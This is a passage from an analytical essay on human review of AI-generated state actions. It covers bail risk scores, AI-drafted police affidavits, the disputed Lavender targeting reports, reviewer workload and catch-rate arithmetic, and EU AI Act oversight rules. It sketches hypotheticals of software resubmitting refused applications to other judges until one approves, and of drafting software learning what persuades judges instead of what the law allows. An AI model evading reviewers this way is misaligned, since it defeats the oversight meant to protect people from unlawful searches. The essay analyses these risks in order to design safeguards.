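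Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the recommendation | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and about 70% when they did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. An institution that measures only how often its reviewers agree with software will greatly overestimate the software's influence if the reviewers would often have reached the same answer without it.

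The researchers also wanted to know whether the recommendation made decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved without it. Since cases were randomly assigned, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would get into trouble on a signature bond. A difference in how people on signature bonds behave therefore reveals a difference in the judges' errors.

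Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without recommendations, judges give 750 people signature bonds, of whom 200 get into trouble and 550 do not. With recommendations, judges give signature bonds to 740, of whom 180 get into trouble and 560 do not. The recommendations prevented 20 mistaken signature bonds. They also prevented ten mistaken demands for cash bail, because ten more people who would cause no trouble went free without paying. In total there were 30 fewer errors, even though nobody knows which of the people on cash bail would have behaved well.

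In the real trial, the error rate did not change significantly. The recommendation changed few decisions, so it could do little good or harm. Following it automatically would have been worse, mainly because judges would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. The judges' frequent departures from it were therefore reasonable on the whole, although some must have been mistakes.

### Do judges rely on machines too little or too much?

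Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they think this should ease fears of automation bias. Their conclusion seems right for the scores courts have used so far, but it is less relevant to an approval queue. A judge at a bail hearing makes the original decision with the defendant and the lawyers present, and the score is one piece of information among several. A judge who reviews a machine's request may have little information besides the request itself.

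Judges can defer much more to a person's recommendation than to a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If a prosecutor or police officer presents an AI's conclusion as their own, judges may follow it more readily than they would a risk score. None of these studies tested whether they do.

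Frequent overrides can also do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues (2025) on 62 judges, some of whom did better than an algorithm when they overrode it. The successful judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. The others were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict risk. The Allegheny County call screeners also benefited from information beyond the score, but the bail study shows that judges need to know which information matters.

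Overrides would do more harm if the software were better. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a more advanced algorithm could have reduced crime and missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime or missed court dates. A judge who has learned that departing from a crude score is usually harmless might keep overriding a much better one.

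Language models add another complication because they can give reasons with their recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested how a language model would have decided the Dane County cases without a judge, and it did worse than the judges. The model was available by 2024, and newer ones might do better. The test does not show how judges would respond to a model's advice. The trial in which flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o made physicians less accurate comes closer to testing that.

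### Why judges may follow scores selectively

A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. Members of the public in the Dutch experiments were also more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype.

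*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. It concludes that the judges, who faced heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

One likely reason is that a mistaken release is much easier to see than a mistaken detention. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the victim and the press can trace the harm to that decision, but nobody can prove that a person who was detained would have caused no trouble. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow a recommendation to detain and to doubt a recommendation to release. However, a recommendation to release also gives the judge some protection if the release goes badly, which could make release more common.

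Kentucky's experience fits the first possibility, since releases rose a little, led to some visible failures, and then declined. Habit alone could also explain the decline. In Dane County, there is little sign that the recommendations pushed judges in one direction. Seeing the recommendation moved judges towards cash bail in about 3% of all cases and towards signature bonds in about 2%. When judges and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually stricter.

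Courts could spot unnecessary detention more easily by comparing judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. If one judge releases many more people than another and few of the additional people get into trouble, the stricter judge is probably detaining people needlessly. Kleinberg and colleagues made this comparison and found that stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, including some whom the algorithm rated as unlikely to cause trouble, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants.

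## What judges approving AI-generated state actions would face

A judge who consults a pretrial risk score has the defendant and the lawyers in the room. Judges would have a harder job if AI proposed the state's actions. For example, a system might search government records, pick out a person or an address, and write a request to search a home, tap a phone or stop a benefit. A judge would have to approve each request before the state could act, but would hear only the state's side and have many more requests waiting.

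Judges do not yet appear to work through queues of AI-generated state actions, and a decision to stop a benefit usually reaches a judge only if the recipient appeals. But AI already drafts some of the police paperwork that judges rely on, and in one much-disputed account, people approved machine-selected military targets within seconds.

### AI in police paperwork

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells software that drafts officers' reports. Officers must sign an acknowledgement that AI generated the draft, but Criminal Legal News reports that this acknowledgement need not appear in the final version that courts use. Some officers have also pasted AI drafts into official reports without disclosing it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they had "no way to search for these on our end".

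The law review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* notes that an officer's account influences the charges, whether a judge detains the suspect, and any plea bargain, and that decisions about probable cause have traditionally rested on detailed narratives that officers wrote themselves. An officer who applies for a warrant can copy passages from an AI-drafted report into the affidavit, so a judge may be reading AI-written text without knowing it. Nobody can say how often this happens, because some departments cannot identify their own AI-drafted reports.

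When AI drafts an affidavit, the officer still swears that it is true. The oath deters lying, but it protects less against mistakes in a fluent draft that the officer skims and sincerely believes. The officer is then also reviewing machine output, and the judge is relying on how carefully the officer checked it.

A federal judge raised a similar concern in November 2025, in a two-sentence footnote about immigration agents in the Chicago area. The agents had used ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports, and the judge thought this might explain inaccuracies in them (Lauer, 2025). That judge could compare the reports with body camera footage, but a judge reviewing a warrant application usually has nothing comparable to check it against.

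Software may also have picked out the suspect. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police use AI tools to generate leads that their reports never mention. Suppose a tool compares a million people with a description of an offender and wrongly matches one in 10,000. It will match 100 innocent people, and each may look suspicious when an officer describes that person's case alone. A judge who doesn't know about the search has no reason to ask how many people the tool checked or how often it is wrong.

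### Twenty seconds per target

The closest reported example of people approving grave, machine-selected actions in large numbers comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the underlying intelligence.

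One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male. The officer did this knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one person working six hours a day could check 37,000 names in about 34 days. The check could show that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had wrongly marked a man as a militant. More time would have helped only if the officer had also looked at the evidence.

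The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts have orders to verify each target independently, according to The Washington Times (2024). The army told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the army's description of Lavender as "simply a database". But a database can work as a recommendation if officers treat its entries as targets.

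Outside assessments have not settled that question. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is more a criticism of the tools than of the people who checked their output. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried reviews. It also says that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the army. That explanation is a reasonable guess, but the published accounts cannot show how much each cause contributed.

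The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Szor presented their film NAZA, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage (*‘NAZA’*, 2026). The film uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel (Tech Times UK, *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza*, 2026). The army replied that trained people make its targeting decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*). It added that targeting has seven stages and that the people in the film had served only in the first (i24NEWS, *IDF*, 2026). That same month, an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org discussed an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026).

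The army's point about seven stages matters if later reviewers went back to the evidence. If they assumed that the first reviewers had checked it, the extra stages may have added little, just as the second crew member added little in the flight experiment. Settling this would require records of how long reviewers spent at each stage and how many targets they rejected. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer, so it shows how hasty approval can become but not how long a typical review took.

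In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical opinion piece, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that because the laws of war are applied to one attack at a time, thousands of separate approvals reveal very little about the overall result. The same argument applies to courts, where each of 10,000 searches might be lawful on its own even if most of them are in a few neighbourhoods. A judge who sees one application at a time would not notice this, and would probably have no power to act on it.

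### How many judges would it take?

Suppose AI systems send a country's judges 10,000 applications a day. This is an invented figure, nearly 240 times the number that Utah's officers submitted daily in January 2020. If each judge can review applications for six hours a day, then

judges needed = applications × average minutes per application ÷ 360.

| Average time per application | Hours of review per day | Judges reviewing each day |
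|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 56 | 9 |
| 3 minutes | 500 | 83 |
| 12 minutes | 2,000 | 333 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 1,667 |

The median review time in Utah is close to three minutes, but the state's judiciary reported an average of twelve. A court that staffed for the median would probably have too few judges, because total workload depends on the average, which slow cases raise.

Judges also need days off. If applications arrive every day of the year and each judge works 220 days, the court would need about 138 judges to give each application three minutes, or about 553 to give each one twelve. The judges could do no other work on those 220 days.

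A judge who spent three minutes on each application would decide 120 a day, nearly six times as many decisions as the Swedish nurses made in a typical shift.

### How many unlawful actions would get through?

Suppose 1% of the applications, or 100 a day, are unlawful. Nobody has measured what share of them judges would catch, so the rates in this table are illustrations. The first is the imaginary wary reviewer's rate. The other two come from Anthropic's software testers, one overall and one after they had answered 50 or more requests.

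| Catch rate | Unlawful actions stopped per day | Approved per day | Approved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 7,300 |
| 13.6% | 14 | 86 | about 31,500 |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | about 34,700 |

A judge who spends three minutes on each application would reach the fiftieth after two and a half hours. The judge's catch rate would not necessarily drop to 5% by then, because the testers had a different task and much less at stake. But a court that wanted to rely on an 80% catch rate would need evidence that its judges achieved it and kept it up all day.

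Better software would not necessarily reduce the number of unlawful approvals either. Applications take much less work to write with AI, so agencies may submit more of them. If applications rose tenfold while the unlawful share halved, judges would face five times as many unlawful applications.

Giving judges more time per application should help them catch more unlawful actions, but whether the time is well spent depends partly on how many more they catch. Going from three minutes to twelve would take another 1,500 hours of judges' time a day. If that raised the catch rate by ten percentage points, it would stop ten more unlawful actions a day, or one for every 150 extra hours. If it raised the rate by 30 points, it would stop 30 more, or one for every 50 extra hours. That may be a good use of a judge's time when the alternative is an unlawful search of someone's home, but a poor one when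 an agency could quickly restore a benefit it stopped by mistake.

Resubmission could get an unlawful application approved even if each judge is likely to stop it. Suppose every judge has an 80% chance of stopping the application, and the software rewrites it after each refusal and sends it to a different judge. After five attempts, the chance that a judge has approved it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Police officers can also resubmit applications, but it takes them time and they may annoy a judge they will meet again. A court could prevent most of this by sending every revised application to the judge who refused the earlier version, with that version attached.

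### Fluent drafts and repeated mistakes

A weak application by a hurried officer often looks weak. It may leave out an important fact or put information in the wrong field. A language model can fill in every field, cite the right legal test and connect the facts smoothly, even if they do not justify the search. Judges who use clumsy writing as a warning sign would no longer be able to rely on it.

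Flawed ChatGPT-4o recommendations made physicians less accurate in the trial, which shows that trained professionals can miss mistakes in a model's advice. But the trial did not compare fluently written mistakes with clumsily written ones, so it does not show how much of the harm came from the fluent writing.

A bigger problem could arise if developers train the drafting software using records of which applications judges approved. The software would learn what persuades judges, which only partly overlaps with what the law allows. Unlawful requests that judges usually approve would count as successes in training, so the software could come to produce more of them.

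Good drafting also has advantages. Software can follow a court's required format every time, and a developer could design it to search the file for facts that favour the suspect. That might help prevent omissions like those in the Carter Page applications, as long as the facts are in files the software can search.

Machines also repeat mistakes more consistently than people do. Michigan's software averaged wages in the same misleading way for thousands of claimants. Suppose one such fault accounts for all 100 unlawful applications in a day, and each judge independently has a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one judge notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. On average, a judge would first notice the fault in the twentieth faulty application. If the judge refused that application and the court then paused every similar request, about 19 unlawful actions would get through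 instead of 95.

This advantage is easy to lose. If judges also refuse 1% of the lawful applications, the court will have 99 mistaken refusals that day, and someone has to work out which refusal points to a fault in the software. The judge would need to record a specific reason, and the court would need staff with the authority to stop the queue. The calculation also assumes that the fault is visible. If the applications present averaged wages as weekly records, all the judges could miss the problem for the same reason.

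### Would judges do better than other reviewers?

Judges have some advantages over other people who approve machine recommendations. The EDPS points out that reviewers may not override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Judges usually have more secure positions, and the agency requesting a search does not employ them. Courts also have no obvious reason to send judges monthly scorecards of how quickly they clear cases, as Cigna did with its doctors.

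Judges also have a legal duty to decide for themselves, and experience in asking what supports a claim. They do not simply defer to what they are given. The American surveillance court changed or refused 39% of proposed applications in 2025, and judges in Dane County departed from risk recommendations fairly often.

However, those surveillance judges had time and staff, and the judges in Dane County heard from both sides. Judges working through a long ex parte queue would have neither advantage, and their independence from the police would help little if the police supplied all the facts.

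A recent dispute in Georgia shows why it matters that judges hear the other side. In January 2026 the FBI used a search warrant to seize more than 600 boxes of 2020 voting records from Fulton County. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Seized Voting Records With Faulty Affidavit, Judge Hears* (2026) reports that in March a witness for the county told a federal judge that the affidavit had repeated fraud claims that earlier investigations had disproved, and that the irregularities it described were common in elections. The witness may be wrong, and there is no suggestion that AI wrote the affidavit. But the court heard this objection only after the seizure, and only because the county knew about the search and could afford to challenge it, whereas a person under secret surveillance can't challenge it because they don't know about it.

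Requiring reasons only for refusals, as Utah does, makes approval the easier choice. A court could instead ask the judge to name the facts that justify each search. That would remove the imbalance, but a tired judge might copy the facts from the application. There is no good evidence yet that this requirement improves decisions.

Rare refusals and weak feedback make mistakes more likely. A judge at the three-minute pace would see about one unlawful application a day among 120, and would seldom learn of those approved by mistake. Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they had better feedback than judges would. Judges can reasonably be expected to catch more than Anthropic's testers did when an application plainly lacks a required fact, but they may do no better than anyone else when an affidavit leaves out a fact that would have undermined it.

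### Planted tests and judge-first review

Planted test cases are the most useful safeguard to introduce first, because without them a court cannot tell whether any other safeguard works. If each of 83 judges received one planted unlawful application a day and the catch rate was around 80%, the court could estimate its overall rate to within about nine percentage points after one day. An individual judge would take about 83 working days to receive that many planted cases, so the method is much better for evaluating the system than for disciplining individual judges.

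The fake applications would need a legal basis, since someone normally has to swear to an application, and the software would have to cancel any approval before the police could act on it. They could test whether a judge notices a wrong address or a missing element of the offence, but could not easily test whether a judge would discover a fact that the application omits. Planting them may also make judges refuse more good applications, as the simulated breast-screening task suggests.

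Judges could also form their own view before they see the machine's. An experiment in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, supports trying this. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples, and a simulated AI was always wrong about one type. People who worked without the AI made few mistakes on those samples, while those who saw its suggestions got about a third of them wrong.

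Radiologists in breast-screening programmes can form a view before seeing the software's recommendation because they have the original scan. A warrant application is itself the recommendation, so the court would have to separate the evidence from the request. The judge could first read the evidence and write down what search, if any, it justifies, and only then see what the software requested. This would be a good way to catch requests that are too broad. But the judge would still rely on the software's choice of evidence, and writing a view first would take longer than three minutes.

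Even this arrangement might become less effective over time. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. Judges who compare their own answers with the machine's 30 times a day could gradually start making its mistakes, so a court would need to keep testing them.

### Limits, audits and automated screening

The results from the appeals courts and the patent office support limiting how many applications each judge decides, but they do not show how many warrant applications a judge can handle safely. In Yan's short experiment, people with fewer requests did not review them more strictly, so a limit helps only if judges use the extra time to check more.

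A limit also needs a rule for the applications that exceed it. If 10,000 applications arrive each day and judges have time for 5,000, the backlog grows by 5,000 a day and the pressure to hurry returns. One option is to let unreviewed applications lapse. Agencies would then have to decide which searches mattered most, much as they do now when officers write each application themselves. Urgent cases would need a separate route, which agencies would be tempted to overuse.

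Judges could instead approve a class of actions in advance and audit a random sample. For example, they might allow an agency to pause a benefit whenever two independent records show that the recipient has died. This replaces thousands of hurried decisions with a single careful one, but it suits some actions much better than others. A judge could not properly approve home searches by category, because the Fourth Amendment requires each warrant to be specific.

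Sampling also stops few individual mistakes, even when each review is thorough. With 500 hours a day, judges could spend three minutes on each of 10,000 applications or an hour on each of 500 chosen at random. If 1% of applications are unlawful and judges catch every unlawful one in the hour-long reviews, they would stop an average of five a day. With three-minute reviews, they would stop the same number if they caught only 5% of the unlawful applications, and about 14 if they caught 13.6%.

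The audit would reveal roughly how many actions were unlawful and why, so the agency could fix a repeated fault at its source. A sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of applications, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. Audits therefore suit actions that an agency can quickly reverse, but they are a poor substitute for prior approval of a search, because nobody can undo a search.

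The most impressive single result comes from automated screening, where Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers saw. If a court's software did as well, it would leave the judges 11 unlawful applications a day. But deciding whether facts amount to probable cause differs from recognising a destructive command, so the 89% figure may not carry over. Judges who read only the applications that the software let through might also catch few of the unlawful ones, as the testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the check had missed.

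A better use of screening may be to decide where judges spend their time. Suppose the software marks 500 of the 10,000 applications as doubtful, including 80 of the 100 unlawful ones. Judges could spend 30 minutes on each doubtful application and about a minute and a half on each of the others, and the total would still be about 500 hours. Unlawful applications would make up 16% of the doubtful group instead of 1%, so judges would have more reason to look for them. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided its scans in a similar way and found more cancers with less reading. No court has yet shown that this works for warrants. The court would need to control the screening software, which should not share data or design with the drafting software, because both might then make the same mistakes.

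### What the EU's rule on automation bias requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a mistaken match in these areas can do great harm.

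None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses in criminal proceedings and public services. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

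Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that Article 14 should not place its duty only on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, but the court or agency that uses the system controls workload, training and staffing, which also contribute to automation bias. The Act separately requires users of high-risk systems to choose competent overseers and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this requirement should include making overseers aware of automation bias, but the Act does not say so explicitly.

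Awareness may not be enough. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who read a warning about AI errors misclassified 15% to 19% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 24% to 35% of those who read no warning. But a repeat of the test found no clear difference, with 32% misclassified by those who read the warning and 35% by those who didn't. The warning seemed more useful after the AI was turned off, when people who had read it no longer did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI. A company that meets its duty with an on-screen notice may therefore change very little while a judge is using the system.

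Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the duty. One bad approval cannot prove automation bias, because a careful person can make the same mistake. Proof would require many decisions and usually an experiment, though experts could look for suspicious patterns in the times the system recorded. Proof also requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult in law, where the only way to check a judge's decision is another legal procedure.

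These objections are less serious for a court with a very long queue. It would have thousands of decisions to analyse, and it would know the right answer for at least some of them if applications with an undisputed flaw were planted in the queue. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, though they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require everywhere. They would settle for technical standards that refer to the current state of research. For a system that proposes searches of people's homes, testing seems to cost little compared with employing the judges.

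They also warn against making reviewers too distrustful. A provider worried about its legal duty could design the system to make people doubt every output, and reviewers would then reject good recommendations too. In a benefits office, that could mean refusing to correct an underpayment.

EU data protection law sets a stricter test for what counts as a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a ruling in which the EU's top court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the lender's final choice depended decisively on it, even though a person at the lender could have decided differently. They conclude that an agency could satisfy the AI Act's rule on oversight and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. The EDPS similarly recommends that institutions presume a process is automated wherever reviewers rely heavily on the system's recommendations. Separate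 EU rules cover most police data, so the stricter test is more likely to help someone whose benefits an agency has stopped than someone whose home the police want to search.
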